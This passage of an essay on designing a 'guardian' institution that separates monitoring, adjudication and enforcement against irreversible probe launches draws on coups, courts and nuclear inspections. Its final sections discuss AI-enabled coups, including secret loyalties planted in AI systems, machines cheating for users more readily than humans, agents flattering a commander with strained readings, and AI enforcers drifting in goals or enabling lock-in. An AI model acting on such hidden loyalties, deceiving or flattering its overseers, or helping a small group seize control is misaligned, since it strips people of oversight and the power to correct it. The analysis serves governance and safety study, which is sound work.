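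The German court's best-known difficulty in those years came from a ruling that was easy to understand. In 1995 it held that Bavaria could not require a crucifix in every state primary classroom. Large crowds protested, and within months the Bavarian parliament passed a new law that kept the crucifixes but gave parents a way to object. Voters knew about the ruling, and many of them wanted the state to resist it. Publicity helps an adjudicator only if the public is on its side, and an adjudicator that allowed an unpopular launch could meet similar resistance.

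For the guardian, Vanberg's argument also suggests that some orders will be much easier to enforce than others. Anyone with a satellite picture can see whether soldiers are still at the launch site, but few people could tell whether the enforcer had disabled the probes' copying software or only claimed to.

### Rival forces and failed coups

In the earlier arithmetic, five forces under separate commands looked much safer than a single enforcer. The best test of that idea is the work of the political scientist Erica De Bruin. In *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin, 2021), she describes building a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years from more than 2,200 sources. It records who supervised each force and how it was staffed, equipped and deployed. It also includes cases where counterbalancing failed. Many earlier studies had looked mainly at rulers who used counterbalancing and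 survived, so they could not show whether it had saved them.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who have counterbalanced their armies, which supports dividing the enforcer. The earlier arithmetic relied on a commander's trouble recruiting two of her four colleagues, but in De Bruin's evidence, which includes sixteen case studies, such difficulty in coordinating matters less than some soldiers' incentive to resist. A presidential guard, for example, fights the new rulers because it can expect them to disband or demote it. Each of the guardian's five forces should therefore have something to lose under a usurper, such as a pension fund that the usurper could seize, because forces that expected to do equally well under anyone might all stand aside.

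Her other main result is that counterbalancing does not make coup attempts less frequent, and that creating a new force raises the risk of an attempt in the following year, apparently because officers in the regular army resent it. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, giving a 2% yearly chance of a successful coup. Suppose also that a new force cuts the success rate to 30% but raises the chance of an attempt to 7% in its first year. The chance of a successful coup that year rises slightly, to 2.1%. If attempts then return to 4%, it falls to 1.2%. A guardian would do best to create all five forces when it is founded, before any of them has a position to defend. Adding a second force later, because the first has become frightening, would be most dangerous in the new force's first year.

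According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin acknowledges that rulers who already expect a coup are more likely to create a new force, so the risk of a coup may lead to the new force, rather than the reverse. She could not find evidence to settle which it is. New popular militias and intelligence services were followed by a higher risk of coup attempts, but new presidential guards and militarised police showed no statistically significant link. The monitor is in effect an intelligence service, so the guardian's soldiers might resent it more than they would resent another armed unit.

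Counterweights also made attempted coups more likely to turn into civil wars. In the Dominican Republic, a coup in 1963 was bloodless, but one in 1965 led to war. A reviewer for PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, wanted to see whether the results on coup success would hold with other measures of counterbalancing. The reviewer's own research had found that counterbalancing did little to prevent coups. De Bruin limits her findings to traditional military coups in countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States. The findings therefore apply better to a commander who turns on the other bodies than to a president who ignores a judge.

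The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied how soldiers decide which side will win a coup. His book *Seizing Power* draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer tries to join the side he expects the others to join. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, and that they did not want to get their soldiers killed for a losing cause.

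His most striking case is the Soviet coup of August 1991, in which the plotters had far more force than Yeltsin, who was resisting the coup. Yeltsin's supporters spread word that units were deserting the plotters in large numbers, and the plotters called off their attack on parliament because they were almost certain that their troops would not obey. Two years later, when Yeltsin himself attacked parliament, most of the army's commanders thought he was likely to win.

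Singh's findings suggest that soldiers at the launch site would care less about the adjudicator's reasons than about whether other soldiers had started to leave. He advises plotters to use their broadcast to claim that they have already won, and to say little about the justice of their cause. The adjudicator should not lie, but it could publish a running list of units that had acknowledged its order, with pictures of those that had withdrawn. Singh also found that coups by senior officers succeed more often than coups by junior ones, because generals can persuade the rest of the army that the outcome is settled. This puts the adjudicator at a disadvantage, because its most likely opponent is the commander.

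Reviewers think Singh undervalues loyalty. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that his data leave out every coup before 1950. In February 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and for some hours undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Emperor Hirohito then ordered the army to put down the revolt and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if the generals did not act. Because even the rebels regarded his authority as divine, no one with influence could keep supporting them. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station, as Singh would recommend, but President Erdoğan reached the public by mobile phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

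The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana in which the plotters controlled the messages but loyal mid-level officers arrested them. In such cases, officers' loyalty is hard to separate from their expectations about what other officers will do. An officer in Tokyo who did not believe in the emperor's divinity still had to consider that most other officers did.

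### The rulings that courts avoided

These studies and cases probably make courts look more powerful than they are, because judges who expect defiance often avoid provoking it. In 1864, during the Civil War, the US Supreme Court declined to review the military trial of Clement Vallandigham, a politician who had denounced the war, saying it had no jurisdiction over a military commission. In 1866, with the war over, it ruled in Lambdin Milligan's case that the army could not try civilians where the ordinary courts were open, and Milligan went free. The two cases reached the Court by different legal routes, so fear of defiance may not explain the different outcomes. But a count of rulings against the army would include Milligan's case, in which the ruling was obeyed, and omit Vallandigham's.

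In the earlier example of a hundred dangerous projects, the commander obeyed all eighty orders she received because the judges never sent the twenty she would have refused. If the judges predicted her reaction correctly only nine times in ten, they would issue 74 orders and she would obey 72. Her compliance rate would still be 97%, although she was willing to stop only 80% of the projects.

District judges in the United States have kept ruling against the administration since 2025 while it disputed their orders, so they seem to have been less inclined to avoid conflict. The American counts may therefore be a better guide to how an armed body behaves when judges are willing to rule against it. However, those judges could hope for support from higher courts, Congress and the next election, and none had reason to expect soldiers at the courthouse.

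A new guardian would also start without the loyalties that courts draw on. Korean soldiers had grown up in a country whose citizens remembered military rule and had ended it in 1987. The country's Constitutional Court opened in 1988 and had removed one president, Park Geun-hye, in 2017, before it removed Yoon. Russia's Constitutional Court had been working for less than two years when it ruled against Yeltsin, and a guardian's adjudicator would be just as new when it heard its first hard case. Age doesn't guarantee obedience, though, since the US Supreme Court was more than seventy years old when the garrison at Fort McHenry turned away the Chief Justice's marshal.

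International courts come closer to the guardian's position, since no army has a tradition of loyalty to them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours, and ordered it to pay compensation. The United States, which had already stopped taking part in the case, vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and never paid.

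Libya, by contrast, obeyed the same court eight years later. Its army was occupying the Aouzou Strip, a stretch of desert on the border with Chad, when the court awarded it to Chad in February 1994. Libyan troops left by the end of May, observed by the United Nations. But Libya had agreed to take the dispute to the court, had lost a war against Chad in 1987, and was under United Nations sanctions for other reasons, so it might have had more to lose by keeping the strip than by leaving. An enforcer that held the probes and had decisive force would have less to fear from defying a ruling than Libya did, and far more to lose by giving up the probes.

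## Evidence on whether separated bodies act in time

Libya's soldiers took almost four months to leave the Aouzou Strip after the court ruled, even though Libya was cooperating. The guardian has only ninety days to find the probes, rule on them and stop them. Nuclear inspections provide the longest record of separate bodies trying to do something similar.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

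The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. If its inspectors cannot account for nuclear material, the director general tells the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 governments. The board decides whether the state has broken its agreement. If it has, the board must report the state to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

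These bodies correspond roughly to the monitor, the adjudicator and the enforcer. But the board's members are governments, and some may be friendly with the accused. The Security Council also decides for itself whether to act, and any of its five permanent members can veto action. The guardian's enforcer would have no such choice under its charter, although it might still decide for itself.

| Case | Detection | Finding by the board | First nuclear sanctions by the council | Force outside the procedure |
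|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | February 1993: the IAEA demands access to two suspected waste sites | April 1993, seven weeks later | October 2006, thirteen and a half years after the finding | None, though the United States considered bombing in 1994 |
| Iran, first case | August 2002: an opposition group reveals a secret enrichment plant | September 2005, three years later | December 2006, fifteen months after the finding | None openly, though malware damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 |
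| Iran, second case | 2018: the IAEA begins investigating undeclared sites | June 2025, about seven years later | None on this finding by November 2026 | Israel bombed Iran the day after the finding, and the United States soon joined in |
| Syria | April 2008: the United States shows the IAEA evidence of a secret reactor | June 2011, three years later | None | Israel had destroyed the reactor in September 2007 |

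North Korea had the quickest finding and the slowest sanctions. Inspectors' samples in 1992 suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the IAEA demanded access to the waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board ruled against it on 1 April 1993. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider withdrawing but imposed no sanctions, partly because China opposed them. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's known plutonium programme from 1994 until 2002. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006, and the council imposed nuclear sanctions five days later. Most of the delay came after the board had ruled, so a faster ruling could not have helped much.

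In the first Iranian case, the board held back while Britain, France and Germany negotiated, then reported Iran to the council in February 2006. The council told Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran did not comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

The second case is an investigation into traces of uranium at undeclared sites, which USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) dates back to 2018. The board found Iran in violation on 12 June 2025 but put off reporting it to the UN Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement on behalf of four Western powers, lists five meetings between June 2025 and June 2026 at which the board chose to wait, although the IAEA's statute required it to report. The board voted to report Iran on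 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, according to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). It took 454 days to report its own finding, about five times as long as the guardian has for all its steps. bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) adds that the report imposes no new sanctions by itself, and that Russia and China could veto any.

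Some of this waiting was sensible. A state can stop a nuclear programme, so giving it another chance may work. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, two years before the board's first finding, mainly because of international pressure. The table also leaves out any states that chose not to cheat because they expected inspectors to catch them. But giving another chance after day ninety to a group with probes on the launch pad would not help. Under the charter, each ruling should therefore go to the enforcer automatically, without a second vote on whether to send it.

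### Bombing before the ruling

In Syria, Israel acted much faster than the IAEA's procedure. It obtained photographs of the reactor in early 2007 and destroyed the reactor on 6 September, without telling the IAEA what it had found. The agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, later complained that Israel had bombed first and asked questions later. Syria cleared the rubble and put up another building, which made inspection harder. Still, nobody rebuilt the reactor, and Islamic State later controlled much of the surrounding province. Israel did the detecting, judging and bombing itself in about six months. This may be the best historical case for giving all three functions to one body.

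Iraq is a good reason to distrust that case. In March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later and found no such programme. States acting on their own judgment were sure enough to use force against both Syria and Iraq, but they were right only about Syria.

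The attack on Iran in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, but inspectors also lost much of what they knew. Before the attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Afterwards Iran suspended cooperation. Murphy reports that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but nobody outside Iran can verify how much survived. A second war broke out in February 2026. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the IAEA had visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but no other facility, and that in November it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material.

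Iran blames the attacks for this. It told the agency that inspections cannot resume until the United States lifts its military threat, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reports that an American diplomat had dismissed Iran's security concerns in September, noting that inspectors had kept working in Ukraine throughout a worse war. Whoever is right, the attacks were followed by a loss of monitoring. If the guardian's commander bombed the launch site on day eighty-five, the group could likewise hide its surviving probes and turn the inspectors away, and people who had thought the guardian fair might help the group.

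### Vetoing the monitor

The Security Council's permanent members have also disabled monitors directly. The clearest case is from the Syrian civil war, in which Russia fought on the government's side. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty banning these weapons, but at first it could establish only whether somebody had used them in Syria. In August 2015 the council, with Russia's vote, created a joint UN and OPCW investigation to name those responsible. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two.

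One of the four was a sarin attack that killed more than eighty people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. On 24 October, two days before the investigators published their finding, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. It vetoed another renewal on 16 November and a thirty-day extension the next day, which ended the investigation. Russia reasonably objected that the investigators had not visited the town and could not vouch for how others had handled the samples. But a rival draft that would have renewed the mandate with Russia's preferred changes won only four votes, and Russia then chose no investigation rather than one it considered flawed.

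No member state has a veto in the OPCW's conference. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Its new team published its first findings in April 2020, blaming the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. Restoring the ability to assign blame and completing the new investigation took about two and a half years. The team could still only report its findings, and the members' main sanction was to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021.

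Something similar has happened to the monitoring of sanctions on Iran. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended the UN Security Council's earlier sanctions. Under an unusual safeguard, they would return thirty days after a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, unless the council voted to keep them off. A veto could therefore help restore the sanctions but could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned that September.

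Russia and China say the return of UN sanctions on Iran was unlawful. Although they could not veto the sanctions, they could block the UN from monitoring them. Arab News reports that the Security Council's sanctions committee had not met in the year since its return, and *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (The National, 2026) reports that it had no chair and no panel of experts. *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (Massoud, 2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, which had 11 votes in favour and only theirs against.

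The UN General Assembly must now hold a debate after each Security Council veto, where the countries that cast the veto may explain themselves but do not have to. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes the debate on 1 October, at which China blamed the United States for abandoning the 2015 deal and for attacking Iran during negotiations. The assembly could not override the veto, so the panel stayed closed.

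The guardian's monitor should have the kind of protection that the sanctions had. Its mandate and budget should continue unless a large majority votes to end them. If the monitor needed yearly renewal and faced a 5% chance of a veto each year, it would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. This protection would also make a corrupt or useless monitor hard to close, but replacing its leaders by majority vote would be safer than letting one state shut it down.

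### Courts with nobody to sit

A government that dislikes an adjudicator can also block appointments to it. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) used to have the final word in trade disputes. It had seven members and needed three to hear an appeal, and every WTO government had to accept each appointment. From 2017 the United States blocked them all, complaining that the body exceeded its authority and repeatedly missed its ninety-day deadline, among other things. By 11 December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear an appeal, and her term ended in November 2020. The United States was still blocking appointments in 2025, after more than eighty proposals to resume them.

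World Trade Organization panels still rule on disputes, but a government that loses can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and the ruling has no legal effect until the appeal is over. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore. The European Union, China and other members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead. In 2022 these arbitrators settled a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen fries in under ninety days, so appeals can be decided quickly when there is someone to hear them. But the agreement covers only disputes between governments that joined it in advance, and the United States has not joined.

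Requiring unanimous consent makes such a blockage likely. If twenty states must all accept a judge, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 64%. A majority vote would prevent a single state from blocking an appointment, but it would let a majority faction choose all the judges.

In the United States, one agency inspects workplaces and another, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), hears employers' challenges. Congress made the commission completely independent of the inspectors, according to OSHRC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget and Justification* (2026). The commission has three seats and needs two members to decide a case, but it had only one member from April 2023 and none from May 2025. Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker-safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025) reported 31 cases waiting,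 some since 2017. While a case is under review, the employer does not have to fix the hazard or pay the fine. At one poultry company, a 16-year-old worker died while the company was contesting a penalty for an earlier death and had no legal duty to make the changes. A prompt ruling might have saved him, but nobody can be sure.

The Senate confirmed one new member of OSHRC in October 2025, but National Law Review's *Jonathan Snare Confirmed to OSHRC* (2025) explains that the commission cannot decide anything with only one member. The following month, Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Morgan Lewis Partner Sworn in as Safety Review Board Chair* (2025) reported that at least 30 cases were still waiting. The commission's April 2026 budget request lists seven political vacancies at its review level. From May to September 2026, the recent decisions on its website were all by its lower judges, which suggests,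 but does not prove, that the commission still could not rule.

A commission with one member can cause more delay than an empty one. A lower judge's decision becomes final after thirty days unless a member takes the case up for review. Ogletree Deakins' *New Challenges Loom for OSHA and OSHRC Amid Quorum Issues* notes that taking up a case does not require a quorum, but deciding it does. A single member can therefore stop a decision from becoming final without being able to replace it. When there are no members, new decisions take effect. The website shows three cases going up for review between May and September 2026, and they may have joined the queue.

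The lower judges have kept most of the system running. They closed 1,753 cases in the 2025 financial year, and their backlog fell from 1,410 to 1,272. The guardian's adjudicator could likewise let a first ruling take effect at once, with appeals afterwards. Its charter should also forbid opening a review without enough judges to finish it. Judges could stay in office until their successors arrive, as they do at the International Court of Justice, but a state that likes the present judges might then block their successors.

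Vacancies may also be deliberate. The US National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump fired one of its members, and regained it a year later with two of his nominees, according to National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026). Its regional offices kept investigating some complaints, but the board could not issue final decisions. In May 2026 the administration fired a member of the commission that hears mine-safety disputes. In *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026), Bloomberg Government expected the firing to leave the commission without a quorum that August.

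A group that wants to launch probes gains more from an empty court than from a corrupt one. A bribed judge might confess, and has to write a ruling that experts can criticise. An empty court issues no ruling, and if the guardian can act only on a ruling, the probes leave on day ninety. Any state that can keep the seats empty can therefore let every launch go ahead.

### AI institutes that can only measure

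Governments have set up bodies to monitor advanced AI without giving anyone a duty to act on their reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills in the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, but not in the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading models. None of the national AI safety or evaluation institutes it covers, including those of Britain, Canada, Japan, Korea and Singapore, had enforcement powers. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot require changes to them.

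The European AI Office is the only evaluation body in the sample that can act on its findings. EU law requires companies to test the models that pose the greatest risks, and the office can investigate companies and impose fines. It is part of the European Commission, which both pursues cases and decides them, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fines. This arrangement is closer to a single body with a court above it than to one that separates detection, adjudication and enforcement.

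Schwab and colleagues regard monitors' lack of enforcement powers as the most important gap in their sample. The guardian's design, however, requires a monitor without those powers, which also makes the monitor less worth capturing. The more serious problem is that no adjudicator has to respond to what the monitor finds. Of the 136 provisions on testing AI, only six are in binding law, and 90 let organisations assess themselves. Of 127 prohibitions, 56% do not specify who would detect a violation. Schwab and colleagues also found no procedure for escalating a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible, and the guardian would handle only such cases.

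Schwab and colleagues studied written rules, so they may underestimate informal influence. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A British minister who read an alarming test result could phone the company. Such pressure may work on a company that wants to keep the government's goodwill, but a group about to leave the solar system would have less reason to respond.

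### Holding the launch until somebody rules

An interim hold, a short stop that expires automatically, is a remedy when a careful ruling would come too late. American federal judges can similarly issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order expires within fourteen days unless the judge extends it, which can normally happen only once, for another fourteen days.

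Suppose the monitor reports the probes on day 50 and the adjudicator needs 50 days to hear the experts and rule. It will finish on day 100, but the launch is on day 90. On day 52 a duty judge on call for such cases reads the report and grants a 28-day hold. If the hold starts when she signs, it ends on day 80, ten days before the launch. She should instead order the enforcer to prepare now and to block the launch from day 85 to day 113. The enforcer then has 33 days to prepare, and the adjudicator will rule 13 days before the hold ends. If the group moves the launch up to day 70, the hold can start earlier, but it still lasts only 28 days.

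| Day | With no hold | With a 28-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | The monitor reports the probes | The monitor reports the probes |
| 52 | The adjudicator is studying the report | A duty judge grants a hold that will start on day 85 |
| 85 | The adjudicator is still hearing experts | The enforcer stops launch preparations |
| 90 | The probes leave | The probes stay on the ground |
| 100 | The adjudicator rules, too late | The adjudicator rules, and its ruling replaces the hold |
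| 113 | | The hold expires if nobody has ruled |

If the adjudicator permits the launch on day one hundred, the group has lost about ten days. But a spacecraft bound for Mars gets a good launch window only about every 26 months, so a 28-day hold at the wrong time could delay it by more than two years. The guardian should pay for such losses, and the duty judge should know the launch window before she signs.

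The enforcer should also use the mildest method that works. It could lock the propellant valves, or remove a part the launcher needs to fly and give it to a third party for safekeeping. Occupying the site would leave soldiers in possession of the probes, and damaging the launcher would make a temporary stop permanent.

#### Who may impose a hold

The monitor would know about the launch first, but if it imposed holds, it would be judging its own report. The enforcer could act fastest, but if it could impose holds by itself, the commander who wanted to disable the launch site on day eighty-five without a ruling could call her raid a hold. A three-day limit would not restrain her if she could renew the hold whenever it expired, because 122 such holds would cover a whole year.

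A duty judge is a better choice, since a judge can read a report and sign an order within hours. Several judges in different countries could take turns, so that a single vacancy or kidnapping would not leave the post empty. The charter should assign cases by lot, because a commander who could choose her judge would pick the most obliging one. The enforcer might still need the power to impose a hold by itself when a launch is hours away and nobody can reach a judge. It could use this power once per project, for three days, and the commander would have to announce the hold publicly and ask a judge to confirm it.

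This arrangement also makes usurpation easier to recognise. A commander can ask for a hold and have an answer by the evening, so if she raids the site after a refusal, or without asking, her soldiers will know that she had a lawful alternative. Without the arrangement, she could claim on day eighty-five that she had to choose between breaking the charter and losing the galaxy.

#### When no ruling comes

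If the hold lapses on day 113, anyone who can delay the adjudicator past that date can let the group launch the probes. The group's lawyers would ask for more experts, and a friendly state would leave a judge's seat empty, as happened at the WTO. If the hold instead continues until there is a ruling, people who want to stop a harmless project can use the same tactics, and a court without judges would leave every hold in place.

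Renewing the hold always looks reasonable. Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance that the probes would never stop copying themselves, and that releasing such probes would be 10,000 times as bad as delaying a harmless project for another 28 days. If that delay counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 100 if the hold lapses and about 1 if it continues. So the duty judge renews it, and if she has learned nothing new 28 days later, she has the same reason to renew it again. After thirteen holds, a year has passed without a ruling, and an enforcer that can count on renewals no longer needs the adjudicator.

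India's constitution lets a state governor issue temporary laws, called ordinances, when the legislature is not sitting. They expire six weeks after it meets again unless it approves them. In Bihar, governors reissued ordinances each time they were about to expire. The economist D. C. Wadhwa found that they had kept 256 ordinances in force this way between 1967 and 1981, some for as long as fourteen years. India's Supreme Court condemned the practice in 1986 as a fraud on the constitution. Reissuing the ordinances had taken control of the law away from the legislature, even though each one respected its time limit.

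The charter therefore needs a limit on the total hold time, and different people should decide on the renewal. Three judges who had no part in the first hold could extend it once, from day 113 to day 141. Meanwhile, a substitute panel would take over the case and have to rule by day 141. Under a strict limit, the group could fake its launch preparations, wait for the guardian to use up both holds, and launch the next day. To prevent this, days when the group could not really have launched should not count towards the limit, and the monitor would have to publish its evidence for excluding them.

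If even the substitute panel fails to rule, the probes should stay on the ground, because a launch is permanent and a delay usually is not. The enforcer should still have to leave on day 141, and a custodian with no soldiers could keep the missing part. The guardian would pay the group for each further day out of the adjudicator's budget, which gives the judges a reason to finish. The group would still be blocked without a ruling, and may be right to resent it, but the enforcer would no longer have an excuse to stay. Under one draft treaty on AI, the director-general can make urgent changes to the treaty's technical limits alone, but they lapse after thirty days unless a council approves them. This simpler rule works better for a threshold, which the council can tighten again the next month, than for probes, which can't be called back after launch.

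A hold solves the problem of a slow adjudicator only if the enforcer is willing to act. In March 1999 Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the authorities had not told of his right to contact his consulate. Germany went to the International Court of Justice on 2 March. The next day the court ordered the United States to do everything it could to delay the execution until the court had ruled. Arizona executed him that day. In June 2001 the court held that its interim orders are binding and that the United States had broken this one.

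## Whether automated enforcement changes the answer

Arizona's officials were physically able to ignore the court. A guardian might try to build an enforcer that cannot. Some writers on the long reflection expect advanced AI to exist before the reflection starts, so machines could do much of the work of finding launch sites, locking propellant valves and guarding gates. They might follow the charter more reliably than any commander, but they might also obey a commander who had broken it, where human soldiers would hesitate.

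### An enforcer without soldiers

A commander who wants to keep the launch site needs hundreds of people, and any of them can refuse, warn the adjudicator or obey half-heartedly, as soldiers in Seoul did in 2024. Suppose the occupation takes 300 soldiers, and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing the plan beforehand. The probability that the plan stays secret is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If ten technicians and a fleet of machines can do the same work, that probability rises to about 90%.

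Machines would solve other problems for her. Her officers doubted that she would ever give them their share of the probes, but machines would not need one. Much of the risk that had kept her obedient came from people who might refuse to help her or to tell her where to aim. AI analysts under her command could also replace the monitor. She would still need fuel and spare parts, so suppliers could stop her with a boycott until machines ran the refineries too.

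Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways AI could let a small group seize power without the cooperation from others that this has always required. Leaders could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty to himself, so that they serve the institution until he tells them otherwise. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, break into computers or design weapons. In the guardian, a commander might demand machines that answer only to her, an engineer at the supplier might plant a secret loyalty, and the supplier's executives might keep a better model than the one they sell.

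*Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal for making states' AI agents keep to international agreements, explains why a machine might break a treaty more readily than an official would. A machine has no moral objections unless somebody builds them in, is less likely to go to the press, and is unlikely to be deterred by prison, foreign sanctions or the next government. The proposal cites experiments in which people tried to get humans or machines to cheat for them, and the machines complied far more often.

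Human refusal doesn't always help the guardian, though. Soldiers might share their commander's reluctance to stop projects from their home country. A machine wouldn't have that national loyalty unless somebody built it in, and if its makers could reliably tie it to the charter, it would try to stop those projects too.

### A charter that can answer questions

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the hopeful case for automated enforcement. They assume AI systems that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Governments often fall because soldiers launch a coup or stand aside during one, and replacing soldiers with AI systems that share the institution's goals would remove that danger. On this view, removing people who could refuse orders is an advantage because it protects whatever goals the founders chose.

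A written charter cannot cover every case. The Bible doesn't record enough of its writers' views to show what they would think of a new technology. But the guardian's founders could spend years discussing hard cases with an AI system and then store it. If somebody later builds a probe that copies itself only on command from Earth, the adjudicator could start up the stored system and ask whether the founders would have called launching it irreversible.

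Computers can keep such a record almost perfectly. If each of three copies independently has a one in a thousand chance of getting a digit wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a million, and adding more copies lowers it further. Keeping the copies in different countries protects the record against earthquakes and fires.

Acting on the goals is harder than storing them, because an AI system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning may change its goals. An enforcer that has spent ten years chasing launchers may come to treat every rocket as a threat. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes resetting systems often to a state that testers have already examined, and starting a fresh copy for each important decision, given only the information it needs. Because the order of the evidence might sway a copy, several copies could receive it in different orders and compare their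 conclusions. Systems that need long experience would work under less experienced supervisors that could veto anything catastrophic. The paper acknowledges that such treatment might seriously wrong the systems if they have moral status.

They also expect an institution with complex goals to have one central source interpret them, while supervisors check that the other systems intend to follow its interpretation. This resembles the relation between the adjudicator and the enforcer. To avoid depending on one interpreter, the institution could have several and settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

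An institution that was very afraid of drift could also shield its systems from any argument that unsettled them, or even halt progress in philosophy. A guardian that did this would defeat its own purpose, since the long reflection consists largely of philosophy. A better model is an institution that allows change only through approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection. The guardian would need such a process, for example to adjust the threshold for a prohibitive cost. But whoever controlled the process could also use it to tell the enforcer that occupying the launch site was now lawful.

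The claim that such an institution could last for millions of years assumes that it has the dominance mentioned earlier, can make as many reliable AI systems as it wants, and tries to keep control. It may have to stop anyone else from building a rival force or leaving for space without permission, which is close to the guardian's job. It could even assign an AI system to watch every person, although *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that much less surveillance would probably be enough. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a plural society would ever create such an institution.

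Dominance also makes the engineering easier. An institution that can ban rival AI can use slow systems that its engineers understand well, and spend years testing them. A guardian that has to intercept a well-armed group may need to match that group's newest AI, which nobody has had years to test. Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that lasting institutions are feasible, and they are less sure about keeping AI systems' goals stable than about storing information. If the founders or their engineers get the goals wrong, a dominant enforcer will pursue the wrong goals as reliably as it would have pursued the right ones.

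### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

A more modest plan leaves people in command but has the machines refuse some of their orders. The law-following AI that O'Keefe and others have proposed would be loyal to the people it works for but would not break the law for them. *Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to states, whose AI agents would obey instructions unless these breached a particular treaty. For the guardian, that treaty would be the charter.

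Suppose the commander tells such an agent to keep guarding the launch site after noon, when her order seems to expire. Before acting, the agent looks for provisions that the instruction might breach and considers how they apply. If the text is unclear, it may consult other relevant law and the rulings of any tribunal attached to the treaty, and rank the possible readings. It estimates the chance that continuing to guard would be a breach and refuses if the chance is above an acceptable level. An agent that accepts a 5% risk and thinks there is a 30% chance that the order has expired stops guarding. To save computing time, it could rely on quick judgment for routine tasks or reuse another agent's analysis.

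If the limit is low, a group could file a plausible legal challenge on day eighty-nine that pushes the agent's estimate above 5% and stops it from blocking the launch. The charter should therefore require agents to treat a current order from the adjudicator as settling the matter. Refusal also protects only against usurpation, because a commander who wants the probes to leave can let them go by giving no instructions. Since the proposal allows for treaties that compel actions as well as forbid them, the charter could require agents to carry out a valid order even if the commander told them not to. But anyone who could forge an order would then control the enforcer.

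The agent also has to know whose reading of the charter counts. *Treaty-Following AI* considers letting agents apply the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties, or giving a treaty its own rules and tribunal. An agent that interpreted the charter by itself would in effect be the adjudicator. It might also favour the commander, since training often leads AI models to tell users what they want to hear. It could accept a strained reading of her order, or assume unlikely facts, and keep guarding the gate. Binding it to the rulings of an outside adjudicator would leave it less room to do so.

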